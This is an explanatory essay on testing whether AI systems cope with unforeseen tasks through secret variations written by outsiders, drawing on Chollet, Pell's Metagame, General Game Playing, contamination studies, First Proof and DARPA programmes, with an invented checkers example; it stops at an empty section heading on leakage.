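# Testing AI on tasks its builders did not foresee: challenges set by outside programmers

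## What the test is for and how it runs

A challenge by outsiders tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cope with tasks that its builders did not foresee. The developer, meaning the people who built or trained the system, first shows it doing a task, such as playing a game or filling in tax forms. Challengers, who had no hand in building the system, then write changed versions of the task, called variations, which neither the system nor the developer sees before the test. If the system copes with the variations, that is evidence that it can learn or reason its way through something new. If it fails, its original performance may have depended on what somebody had built or trained into it.

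### What a demonstration leaves open

Suppose a small company announces that its program has learned checkers, and at a public showing the program beats a strong club player in nine games out of ten. The audience has seen the program's skill but has not seen the program learn, which means turning experience into a skill it did not have before.

The audience at the showing can't tell how the program came to play good checkers. It may well have worked out good play for itself from a modest number of games. But an engineer could also have studied checkers and written what she found into the program, for instance that a king is worth more than an ordinary man, or that a man on the side edge is safe because no opponent can jump over it. Or the program could have trained on so many millions of games that almost every position at the showing resembled one it had already seen. That is a kind of learning,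 but it tells us little about what happens when the game changes.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a developer can give a system any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that the system's score then doesn't show how well it copes with anything new. Demonstrations of skill mislead us partly because we can infer general ability from skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it, and that ability will help with other things too. A program can become strong at chess in a way that no person could.

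In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. According to Chollet, developers who can see such puzzles solve the abstract form themselves and then code the solution, so the test measures the developers. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, makes the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He writes that one can say the research team beat Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

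Chollet grants that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the system to do the stated task, such as playing checkers. Measuring skill is a problem when the developer or the audience takes the system's performance as evidence of something more general.

### Pell's remedy: games that nobody knew beforehand

In *METAGAME*, Barney Pell (1992) criticized the whole field of computer game-playing, arguing that winning most of its games does not show that a program, rather than its programmer, did the interesting work.

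He bases his argument on a thought experiment, the Gamer's Dilemma. A researcher hears that he will soon receive the rules of some game. He will then have a fixed time to write a program that plays it against people or programs who all play it well, and his pay depends on the results. If the game turns out to be chess, experts can give him Deep Thought, a champion chess program of the day. If the game is unfamiliar, their advice still leaves him to do the thinking. They can recommend searching many moves ahead, but a searching program needs an evaluation function, a formula that rates positions, and he has to decide what goes into it. They can recommend building in the goals and subgoals of an expert at the game, but he first has to find one. Even a database of every position requires him to work out how to list the positions and leave out the impossible ones.

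The charge also applied to machine learning, since most learning programs of the time improved by watching or playing good opponents. Pell's example was the passed pawn, a chess pawn that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to becoming a queen. Getting it there takes many careful moves, so two unskilled programs playing each other would rarely manage it and would be unlikely to learn what such a pawn is worth. This part of the argument now looks weaker, because in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by starting from the rules and playing millions of games against itself. But DeepMind trained AlphaZero afresh for each game, so the wider complaint still applies. A developer who knows the game in advance can devote effort to that game, through either analysis or training.

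Pell's remedy was Metagame, in which programmers know in advance only the broad class of games their programs will play. A publicly available generator produces new games from that class. The competing programs receive the rules when their programmers can no longer help, so each program has to do any analysis of a particular game itself. The programs play many matches of each game, and the organisers look at overall results and at improvement with experience.

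*METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992), a companion paper, supplies a working game generator and shows the kind of thinking the test calls for. One generated game, which Pell named Turncoat-Chess, has slugs, termites and fireflies on a five-by-five board. A player wins by having no legal move at the start of a turn, and termites and fireflies change sides when they promote. After studying the rules for twenty minutes, Pell found a plan, which was to capture one's own pieces with a firefly and then give the firefly to the opponent by promoting it. He also found a reply, which was to leave the opponent with slugs, because they are hard to get rid of. Programmers had always done this kind of analysis themselves before writing any code.

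*Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) describes METAGAMER, a program that reads the rules of a game in the class and derives from them how much each piece is worth. For known games, its values resembled those that experts use, and it played competitively on its first attempt at a game. Strong play on an unknown game is good evidence, as Pell says, that the program itself did the analysis. But METAGAMER did not learn from experience, so showing that a program learns also requires observing it improve.

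### General Game Playing

Pell's idea became a regular event in 2005 with the International General Game Playing Competition, organised mainly by a research group at Stanford University. According to Genesereth and Björnsson's *The International General Game Playing Competition* (2013), a central program called the game manager sends each player its role, the complete rules in a formal language, and two time limits: one for studying the rules before play begins and one for each move. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* reports that entrants got five or ten minutes to study the rules and then one minute a move. Pell had suggested 24 hours to study the rules. Under either limit, no programmer can work on the game between the arrival of the rules and the start of play.

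The organisers composed the games themselves, often by altering familiar ones to make, for example, checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. Pell had doubts about games from human designers because nobody can predict what they will come up with, although they can test a game first to make sure it is playable. He preferred a public generator because every entrant would then know what kind of game to expect.

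A test of unforeseen tasks should not be predictable. Developers can also now run a public generator for a week and train on its output, which was hardly a concern in 1992. Chollet's guidelines for a good test warn against tasks for which developers can get new data at will.

The final game of the second competition shows how giving programs the rules late can reveal their flaws. Cluneplayer, the winner of the first competition, used the study period to play practice games and set weights on some general rules of thumb. It put a heavy weight on leaving its opponent few moves. The game was a kind of checkers with forced moves, and the best way Cluneplayer found to restrict its opponent was to sacrifice its own pieces, usually with no chance of recapturing. Fluxplayer won the title that year. If the programmer had known the game beforehand, he could have found and fixed the blunder in practice,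 and the audience would never have learned that the program's own analysis went wrong.

CadiaPlayer, one of the programs that dominated later, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games to the end from a given position and averages the results. People designed this method, and it works in a great many games. Genesereth himself asks, in IEEE Spectrum, whether the intelligence lies in the program or in the programmer who invented its recipe. Programmers can't analyze an unknown game in advance, but their program still uses the general method they gave it. That seems fair, since any learner has to start with some method, but it means a win at an unseen game still needs explaining.

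General Game Playing is a contest that ranks its entrants, who prepare for any game that fits a published format. A challenge by outsiders instead starts with one thing that one system has already done in public, and the challengers design their changes around it.

### Why a held-out test set does not answer the question

Most machine-learning research uses a simpler safeguard, the held-out test set. Suppose a developer has 10,000 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog". She sets 2,000 aside, trains the system on the other 8,000, and scores it on the 2,000. A system that had only memorised its training pictures would do about as well as a coin toss, so a good score rules out memorisation alone. It also gives a decent estimate of how the system will do on more photographs from the same source.

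Because both piles come from the same source, they share the same incidental features. If most of the dogs in the collection are standing on grass, a system that looks only for grass will pass. Looking for grass is a shortcut, a strategy that works on the original task by relying on a feature that need not be there. Chollet mentions image systems that rely on surface texture and ignore what the picture shows. The developer also knows exactly what form a test item takes (one photograph, two possible answers) and can build the system around that. Chollet calls success on such a test local generalisation. He distinguishes it from developer-aware generalisation, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

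For the checkers program, a held-out test would consist of positions, or perhaps opponents, that were not in its training. Those games would all use the same board and rules, and the engineer's note about safe squares at the edge would still hold. The audience could watch the program score very well and still not know where its skill came from.

Adding more tasks does not help much if developers know all of them beforehand, because they can then prepare for each. Chollet argues that new levels of a familiar video game do not help much either, because they are still samples from a known distribution. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) list further weaknesses of standard public tests: test items get into training data, and repeated attempts at one test tune systems to that test. They also credit these tests with making it easy to compare systems and follow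 progress over time, because every system faces the same items under the same conditions.

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues object in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that most proposed tests of intelligence measure a system at a single moment, although adaptive systems are distinguished by their ability to change. A single score on the 2,000 photographs cannot show how fast the system reached that score or how much data it needed.

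### The procedure in outline

The checkers company agrees to let four outside programmers, Ruth, Piotr, Hana and Joel, test its program. The company and the programmers are invented. Pell's companion paper is useful for thinking about what they might change, because it lists the rules of American checkers as separate entries for the board, capturing, promotion and the goal. A programmer can change one entry and leave the others as they are.

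Ruth joins the left and right edges of the board, so pieces travel round it as on a cylinder and a man at the side is no longer safe. Piotr lets players decline a capture, which ordinary checkers forbids. In Hana's version, men become kings on the sixth row instead of the eighth. Joel keeps every legal move but reverses the goal, so the player who runs out of moves wins.

The whole procedure has eight steps.

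1. State the claim. The developer writes down the demonstrated capability, the thing the system has actually done, precisely enough that someone else can vary it. "It has learned checkers" will not do. The company should name the rules, the board and the strength of the opponent, and say what it expects to happen when those change.

2. Choose the challengers. They need enough skill to write a good variation and no stake in the result. Ruth and the others should not be the company's friends, and preferably not its competitors either.

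3. Devise the variations. Each challenger changes the demonstrated task in a way that is unanticipated, meaning that neither the system's training nor the developer's design choices prepared for it. The challengers keep their work secret. Any route by which a variation, or something close to it, reaches the system or the developer early is leakage, and a leaked variation tests very little.

4. Check that each variation is fair. Its rules must be clear and the task must be possible. The usual way to find out is to let people try it, which also yields a human baseline: how people perform on the same variation under comparable conditions. If sensible players can make nothing of Joel's game, the program's failure at it would mean little.

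5. Limit the help. The organisers fix an adaptation budget, which covers the time, attempts, data and computing that the system may use to get to grips with a variation. They also settle what may go into the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A programmer who rewrites the harness after reading Ruth's rules has put the human analysis back in.

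6. Run the test. The system receives each variation at the start, as in General Game Playing, and the developer keeps hands off until the end. Someone records every game, including the early losses.

7. Score the results. Wins matter, and so does the course of play: whether the program does better in its twentieth game on Ruth's board than in its first, and how that compares with people who had the same number of games.

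8. Interpret the outcome. The program may fail on the cylinder because it relied on safe edges, or because the harness drew the board wrongly. It may pass because it learned, or because a similar game was in its training all along. The score alone does not distinguish these, so someone has to look at the records.

The first five steps should all come before the system is given a variation. Otherwise, if the program loses badly at Joel's game, the company may say that nobody claimed it could play for the opposite goal, and if it wins, a sceptic may say the game was too easy. A written claim and a fairness check already on file make both arguments much harder to make.

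## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as unanticipated

A usable claim states what the developer has shown, how far the developer thinks the ability extends, and what result would count against the claim. A statement such as "Our program has learned checkers" is too vague for outsiders to refute.

### Making the claim specific enough to fail

Samuel (1959) made a fairly good claim about one of the first checkers programs. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. It also listed what Samuel had supplied: the rules, a "sense of direction" to make the program press on towards a win, and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, without their weights. A sceptic can test this claim, because it is false if the program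 still loses to its author after ten hours.

Samuel added that the principles were, of course, applicable to many other situations. Nobody could test that claim, because he didn't name the situations or say what result would prove him wrong. He was more careful in the body of the paper, where he wrote that his approach had to be reprogrammed for each new application.

His paper also describes changes to the game that he had already provided for. Samuel let games start from any arrangement of pieces, so a challenger who only rearranged the opening would have tested something he had planned for. He also noted that reversing the sign of the scoring formula's term for being ahead in pieces makes the program play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces. This is almost the same as Joel's variation. If Samuel had flipped the sign himself after hearing Joel's rules, he, rather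 than the program, would have adapted to the new goal. A developer should therefore file a list of such provisions with its claim.

Here are three claims that the invented company might make, with invented thresholds.

| Form | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | In ordinary American checkers, the program wins at least seven games in ten against strong club players. | Fewer than 70 wins in 100 games against club players it has not met. |
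| Middling | When outsiders change one rule of checkers, the program needs 50 practice games, and no help from our staff, to play as well as a club player who has had the same practice. | On two or more of four such changes, it loses most of its games to those players after the practice. |
| Broad | The program can do the same, after 200 practice games, for at least four in five two-player board games without dice or hidden information. | It falls short on more than one in five of the games that outsiders pick. |

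Ruth's board has no bearing on the narrow claim, which concerns the program's skill, however the program acquired it. The middling claim is the one she and the other three can test. Four good results on checkers variations would support the broad claim only a little, because each variation is still mostly checkers.

The company will be tempted to advertise the broad claim while defending only the narrow one. It may also want to write that the program can learn "any" board game, but a single failure would refute that. Stating what share of games the program can learn is more honest and makes the claim harder to dismiss over one odd result.

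### Chollet's levels of generalisation

Chollet describes a scale of generalisation that shows how far apart these claims are. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation. Such a program faces no uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to. The narrow claim requires only the next level, local generalisation, which is the kind a held-out test set measures.

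A system with broad generalisation can handle a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its makers could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. He wrote in 2019 that arguably no AI system had reached this level, a judgement that predates today's large language models. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly some other animals.

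The middling claim falls between local and broad generalisation, because the company can't foresee the changes but knows they will be changes to checkers. The broad claim is one of broad generalisation within board games. Even if it were true, it wouldn't show whether the system could handle tax forms.

These levels describe how different a situation is from earlier ones, which could mean those the system has met or those its developer has met. Chollet uses the term system-centric generalisation for handling situations that are new to the system, whatever its developer knew. Developer-aware generalisation requires the situation to be new to the developer as well. Suppose the company's engineer once played checkers on a cylinder and wrote a routine for boards whose edges join. If the program has never met such a board, winning on it would count as system-centric generalisation but not as developer-aware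 generalisation, because the engineer had met one. Chollet points out that the two notions coincide if we treat the developer as part of the system. That is a good way to think about a challenge by outsiders, because they are testing the program and the company together, up to the moment when the company has to stop helping.

### How priors and data buy skill

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over some range of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averaging, each task contributes

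skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it then receives. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that would still be missing if we had the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Chollet measures all three by the length of the shortest computer program that would supply the missing part.

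He gives a small example of why success in training may not be enough. A system is given two points on a line: −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is that everything above zero is true. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right, although that program is longer than the rule.

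The formula also gives less credit for skill that comes from built-in knowledge. Suppose that two programs end up equally good at Piotr's game, in which players may decline a capture. The first started with a tenth of the solution built in and got another three tenths from practice, which left six tenths to work out. Its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second program's engineer built in half the solution. After the same practice, only two tenths remained, so its ratio is 0.2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 0.25. (The numbers are invented and the sums simplified.) Built-in knowledge lowers the second program's ratio in two ways, since it raises the priors and leaves less of the problem to work out.

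Large amounts of training data can also produce skill without much ability to generalise. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations with a good response to each, and meets a new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well, but its ability to generalise would be tiny and would never grow. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days.

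Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a job. Chollet also says his definition of intelligence is only one of many possible ones, and a challenge doesn't depend on accepting it. The useful part for challengers is recording how much the developer put into the program and how much practice it had.

### New to whom?

People who ask whether a task is "genuinely new" can mean three different things.

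A task may be new to the system, meaning that nothing like it occurred in training. Someone can check this for a small program with complete training records. For example, the company could search its stored games for any in which a piece crossed the side of the board.

A task may be new to the developers, in that they neither knew of it nor made any design choice that provides for it. A task can also be new to the program but not to its developers, or the reverse. The engineer with the routine for joined edges knew about a board that her program had never encountered. With language models the reverse is more common, because a model's training data may describe games that nobody at the company has heard of.

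A task may also be new in the sense that no one has ever thought of it. Joel's game isn't new in this sense, since Samuel was already writing about give-away checkers in 1959. Neither is Ruth's, because the organisers of the General Game Playing competition have used checkers on a cylinder.

A variation test can most directly show that a task was unanticipated in the second sense, because the developer files its list of provisions, the challengers keep their variations secret, and anyone can later compare the two. It can show the first sense as far as the training records allow. It can't establish the third, because no search of books and websites can prove that nobody ever had an idea. I think little is lost by this, since a child who learns chess has learned something, however old the game is. The third sense matters only because a game nobody has ever thought of is unlikely to be in the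 training data.

### Measuring the distance from the familiar

"Unanticipated" still needs some standard for how different a variation must be. Researchers have proposed several, and they give different answers for Ruth's cylinder.

The simplest test of whether a task is unanticipated is its distance from the nearest known example. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that we should care most about novelty-based generalisation, which means doing well on problems the system has never seen in training or development. They picture a small ring around every training example and accept a test item only if it falls outside all the rings. They leave open how to measure similarity and how close is too close.

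How far Ruth's game is from the ordinary one depends greatly on what we compare. The opening positions are identical, so by that measure the distance is zero. The rules differ by about a sentence. But the best moves may differ greatly whenever men stand near the sides. Comparing best moves comes closest to what the program has to learn, but it is also the hardest comparison to make, because somebody has to know the best moves.

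Software can measure the distance between texts, but the results can mislead. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tests several such measures on AI agents' attempts at machine-learning tasks to see which agrees best with human judgements of novelty. One uses the distance from an attempt to the most similar earlier one. Another rates an attempt as less novel the more earlier attempts it resembles. The paper concludes that this second measure captures the wrong notion of novelty, because an attempt that resembles many earlier ones may be a creative combination. Similarly, a checkers game that combined Ruth's board with Joel's goal would resemble both of their games but might still need a plan that neither of those games needs.

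A large distance can mislead as well. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-creativity* (2018) gives the example of a new point that lies far from all earlier ones but exactly on the curve y = x². Measured by distance, the point is very new, but it adds nothing new for a learner that has already worked out the curve. Checkers on a twenty-by-twenty board might be similar, because its positions resemble nothing in the training games but much of what the program has learned could still apply.

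Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, bases the measure on the system instead of the examples: how much the system's internal representation would have to change to cope with something new, as a share of the new representation's compressed length. He offers this as a practical approximation to Chollet's generalisation difficulty.

If the program keeps a table of which playable squares touch diagonally, the table for an ordinary board has 49 pairs. Ruth's join adds 7, so an eighth of the pairs in the revised table are new. (Counting pairs only roughly approximates compressed length.) The program would also have to drop its rule that men at the side are safe. But a program that had stored a value for each of a million positions might have to revise a large part of them. The size of the change therefore depends on the program, which fits Alspector's remark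 that novelty is "in the eye of the beholder".

Alspector's measure suits the question better than distance between examples, but he had not tested it and says it needs both theoretical and experimental work. A short edit may also be hard to find. Turning Samuel's program into a give-away player takes little more than a change of sign, but a program that had to discover this from lost games might need a great many.

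A third approach treats novelty as a broken assumption. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, report that SAIL-ON, a US military research programme, focused on novelty that violates implicit or explicit assumptions in a system's model of the world. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, similarly describes changes that designers did not foresee and that leave a system's expertise incomplete or wrong. He sorts them into changes to space (such as turning a flat world into a cylinder), to the things in it, to the processes that act on those things, and to the constraints on what can happen. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, writes that most present systems rest on the assumptions that the environment will not change in important ways and that the system's knowledge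 will stay accurate.

The word "important" is there to exclude trivial changes. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) counts as novel any element absent from the system's earlier training environments. By that definition a purple checkerboard is novel, but it breaks no assumption a sensible player would make.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, treat the two questions separately. They call a situation novel if it differs from everything in the system's experience by more than some threshold, which is close to Sculley's rings. Their second measure, regret, is how much worse the system does than it would with the best possible action. Their example is a simulated cart that must be pushed left or right to keep a pole upright. They took a controller suited to one set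 of physical conditions and ran it under others without letting it adapt. When they changed the strength of the push, its predictions got worse, but over a wide range it balanced the pole as well as before. When they added a steady sideways force, both its predictions and its balancing got worse.

The organisers could therefore run a check on Ruth's game by having a copy of the program play on the cylinder with its learning switched off. If the copy relies on safe edges, it should lose more games than on an ordinary board, and the full program then has something to learn. If the copy wins as often as before, the board may be new, but the program didn't need to adapt to it. That result would still show that the program's existing methods work on cylinders.

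The organisers need to use the copy to decide which variations are new. If they called a variation new only when the program under test failed it, no program could ever pass a new variation.

I think broken assumptions are the most useful of the three for people who write variations, because they give a challenger something definite to attack. Samuel's program looked further ahead when a capture was pending, and he remarked that captures usually leave few moves to consider. A challenger who read that would think of Piotr's optional captures at once. Finding an assumption to attack is harder with a large neural network, because nobody has written its assumptions down, and challengers may discover them only when the network fails.

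### When nobody knows what the system has seen

All these standards are harder to apply to large language models, which learn from much of the text on the internet. Their developers usually can't say whether that text included a particular game or something equivalent to it.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3, which its makers publish, for items that matched test problems in substance but not in wording. The search covered a 1% sample of the data from the first stage of training and all the data from later stages. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. They also tested the filters that developers normally use to remove test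 problems from training data, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the matches.

They then trained the model on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not trained on. When they mixed in reworded problems at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 or 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the related test for MuSR was so hard that the model was close to guessing on it before the training.

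So a model can do better on a problem missing from its training data if the data includes others of its kind. Their results also bear on the idea of rings, because training on the texts that looked most similar to the MuSR problems, but did not match them in substance, barely changed the scores. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. For a challenger, that is a better criterion than how alike two descriptions look.

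One response is to treat "unanticipated" as a matter of degree. Chollet's generalisation difficulty already runs from 0 to 1, and challengers can make a similar but rougher judgement for each variation. A language model has very probably been trained on advice about Joel's game, which is old and has a name. Its training text may mention cylindrical checkers, but probably says much less about how to play it well. Hana's rule, under which men become kings on the sixth row, may appear nowhere, although most ordinary strategy should still work. Joel's goal on Ruth's board might score highest, because a model could have been trained on text about both parts and still have no plan for the combination. The challengers would record their searches and findings, and readers could give more weight to results on the less familiar games. However, these grades rest on judgement, and a search can easily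 miss an old game under another name.

Sculley and colleagues take a stricter view and count only freshly invented tasks. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model, and they want a steady supply of new tasks to replace the used ones. The advantage is that finding out when someone wrote a task is much easier than finding out what is in a model's training data. They accept that other researchers can't repeat the test on the same items with the same confidence. They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which runs AI competitions, and they recommend competitions as the source of new tasks. That is a reason for some caution about the remedy, though their argument about leakage doesn't depend on it.

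A newly written task may already exist in print. Joel could have thought up his game last night, never having heard of give-away checkers, and descriptions of it would still have been in the model's training data. The rings are supposed to exclude such cases, but applying them requires the same judgement of closeness that the strict rule seemed to avoid. I would therefore ask challengers to write their variations fresh, which rules out direct copies, and then to grade how much of each solution was probably already in print.

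The developer's own preparations are easier to determine. The company knows whether anyone on its staff wrote code for cylinders, even though it may not know what its model has read about them, and it should include any such code in the list it files with its claim.

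## Choosing the outsiders and keeping their variations secret

The company's list shows readers what its staff prepared for. Readers also need to know who wrote the variations, what they hoped to find, and whether the company could have seen any of their work early. A win on Ruth's board means little if Ruth's brother works for the company, or if she tried her game on the company's website a week before the test.

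### How many challengers, and how expert

Ruth, Piotr, Hana and Joel write one variation each, and the program might handle all four by luck. If it can handle only half of the variations that people like them would write, it will still pass all four about one time in sixteen, but it would pass twenty only about one time in a million. Twenty variations from Ruth alone would be easier to organise but less informative than twenty from different people, because someone who has joined the left and right edges of a board will probably join the top and bottom next.

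The organisers of First Proof have faced most of these choices. In this series of tests, mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved in their own research but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round, which had ten questions and allowed each contributor only one.

A large group finds it harder to keep a secret. Suppose each challenger has a 2% chance of letting something slip. Then four challengers will keep everything secret about 92% of the time, and fifty will do so about 36% of the time. Organisers can limit the damage by not showing the challengers each other's work, so that one slip exposes only one variation.

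Challengers also need to know the subject. A good checkers player can see why joining the edges of the board matters, while a beginner might change only its colour. Sculley and colleagues doubt that an anonymous crowd can supply tasks that are novel and rigorous enough, and prefer specialists who craft their test cases carefully. But specialists are scarce, and they produce tasks slowly. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable questions a year. The people who know most about a kind of AI system are also the most likely to have worked for its developer or a competitor.

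Experts can misjudge how new their own ideas are. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes statements that each author filed in advance about how new and difficult their problem was. Two logicians wrote that their problem had taken them several days, but a referee then pointed out that someone who knew certain earlier papers well could solve it in a few hours. It's therefore worth having a second expert, who has read different work, look at each variation before the test.

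### Who pays them

A company that pays its own challengers can recruit good ones quickly, but they may go easy on its program because the company decides whom to hire again. Paying challengers for each failure they cause encourages them to write obscure or barely playable games. The organisers can avoid both problems by paying the same flat fee whether the program wins or loses, but they still need someone to fund it.

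Companies already pay specialists for test problems. Mathematicians occasionally receive about $5,000 per problem, according to *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Indian Express. Mohammed Abouzaid, a co-founder of First Proof, declined such an invitation in 2025 because he wanted an independent public effort. First Proof's first round took no outside funding, and none of its authors worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

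The organisers could do without money while nobody formally graded the answers. For the second round, in June 2026, they recruited about 30 expert referees and asked for donations from the companies whose systems they were considering testing. Anthropic and OpenAI donated. The organisers accepted only unrestricted donations, spent them on writing and grading problems, and paid none to their own editorial board. Problem authors had to confirm that they would not do any work for AI companies between March and September.

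OpenAI also had a model in that round, while Anthropic did not enter. First Proof (2026), which announced the third round's results in October, lists both companies as entrants and donors, alongside public and charitable funders. Blind grading gives some protection. In the second round, the referees saw the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so they couldn't favour a donor. But the organisers chose the problems, and organisers who hope for another donation have a reason to avoid problems that might embarrass a donor. Publishing every problem, solution and referee report, as First Proof does, at least lets outsiders look for signs of this.

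### Breaking the system or sampling ordinary use

Organisers can ask challengers to find the program's weak points, or they can ask for games that the challengers would simply like to play.

Dynabench, a website that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, is built to find weak points in language models through a method called adversarial collection. A person writes a test item, sees the model's answer straight away, and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. For instance, a writer might look for a sarcastic film review that any reader would recognise as hostile but the model classes as favourable. Other people then check that the writer's own answer is right. Developers can train a new model on the items, and the writers then start again on the new model.

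It finds weaknesses quickly, because the writer learns something from every answer. It does not show how common the weaknesses are. Suppose the checkers program can cope with nine variations in ten, and Joel tries ten on a copy of it. He has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that defeats it. If he submits only that one, the audience will see a program that fails Joel's test and will not hear about the nine games it could play. Organisers who allow this kind of search should therefore publish the discarded attempts as well. (Whether an item written to defeat one model is fair to that model is a matter for the fairness check.)

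RoboArena (2025), which Atreya and colleagues set up with robot laboratories at seven academic institutions, is closer to sampling ordinary use. Each evaluator chooses a task and a setting, runs two robot-control programs on the task without knowing which is which, and records which did better. The evaluators made more than 600 such comparisons among seven programs. Atreya and colleagues found that these comparisons ranked the programs more accurately than the usual method, in which one laboratory runs a fixed set of tasks.

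Because evaluators are free to set their own tasks, the tasks differ between laboratories. The results can therefore show which program is better than another, but they are a poor guide to whether either meets a stated claim. The blinding is useful in any case. A person scoring the checkers games could watch the full program and the copy with its learning switched off without knowing which was playing.

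Challengers who write the games they would naturally want will often write similar ones, and the developer may have foreseen many of them. A test of unanticipated tasks therefore also needs some challengers who are trying to break the program. Organisers can recruit both kinds if they report the results separately. The share of ordinary games the program passes gives a rough idea of the range it can handle, and the adversarial games show where it fails.

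Challengers who look for weak points will want to study the system first. They can read about it without revealing their plans, and a paper like Samuel's can be enough to suggest a variation. They would learn much more by trying the program itself, but if the company runs it on its own computers, the company can watch what they do.

First Proof tried its questions on commercial models beforehand. For the first round it tested about 20 questions and kept ten, partly to see whether a model could understand the wording and whether it would find an existing answer. The second round dropped two problems after similar trials. A model had immediately reduced one to a known result, and a search had found a reference from which the other followed quickly. Such trials are a good way to catch questions with published answers, but in the second round they also left a final set of ten problems that several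 strong models had already failed to solve.

### What outsiders controlled in earlier programmes

In the late 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a project to find out whether people could build large knowledge bases quickly and reuse parts of them. A knowledge base is a collection of facts and rules that a program can reason with. The project therefore needed tests that the builders had not written themselves. In *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project*, Cohen, Schrag and colleagues (1998) call these tests, known as challenge problems, a central innovation of the project.

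For the crisis-management problem, two companies wrote the scenario and the questions, and teams led by two other companies built systems to answer them. The question-setters gave the systems a batch of new questions, allowed the builders a few days to make repairs, and asked again. Later they changed the scenario and repeated the process. Scores generally rose after the repairs. In another exercise, four organisations wrote programs that planned how a military convoy could get past a blown-up bridge or a minefield, and then had to modify them quickly to handle further problems.

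*HPKB lessons learned*, a note written for a later research project, gives the main measures as the number of questions answered correctly and the rate at which builders added knowledge. It credits Paul Cohen with the complaint that much AI research offers only "existence proofs", meaning that a program either worked or didn't. According to the note, the final specification of the test ran to nearly 100 pages, so the builders knew in detail what kind of question to expect. This made the scores easier to interpret but the questions less surprising.

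The repair period suited DARPA's purpose because DARPA was testing engineers together with their tools, but it would spoil a test of whether a program learns. If the checkers company had four days to work on its program after losing on Ruth's board, any improvement might be the engineer's work. Testers can still use a repair period to measure how much human work a change in the task requires, by comparing scores before and after the repair and counting the hours it took.

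DARPA's LAGR programme (Learning Applied to Ground Robots), which began in 2004, gave developers no such opportunity. The teams all had the same model of robot and sent in their code, which a government crew ran outdoors at sites the teams had not seen. Each robot made three runs over a course so that it could use what it had recorded on earlier runs. Engineers could improve their code between monthly tests, but not between runs. Several teams' code eventually outperformed the navigation software that DARPA had supplied as a starting point. SAIL-ON later hid its novelties from the teams in a similar way.

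The finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2015 had eight tasks for robots in a mock disaster area, such as driving a vehicle, opening a door and turning a valve. The teams knew seven of them well in advance. The organisers kept the eighth secret and changed it between the two days of competition. On one day the robot had to throw a switch, and on the other it had to move a plug from one socket to another. Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. But human operators guided the robots by radio and could work out what to do by looking at the plug. The surprise task therefore showed that the robots' hands and controls were flexible enough for a new job, but not that a robot could work out the job for itself.

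The LAGR arrangement is the best of these models for the checkers company because the outsiders controlled where the test took place and how it was run, and the developers could only wait for the result.

### How a variation leaks

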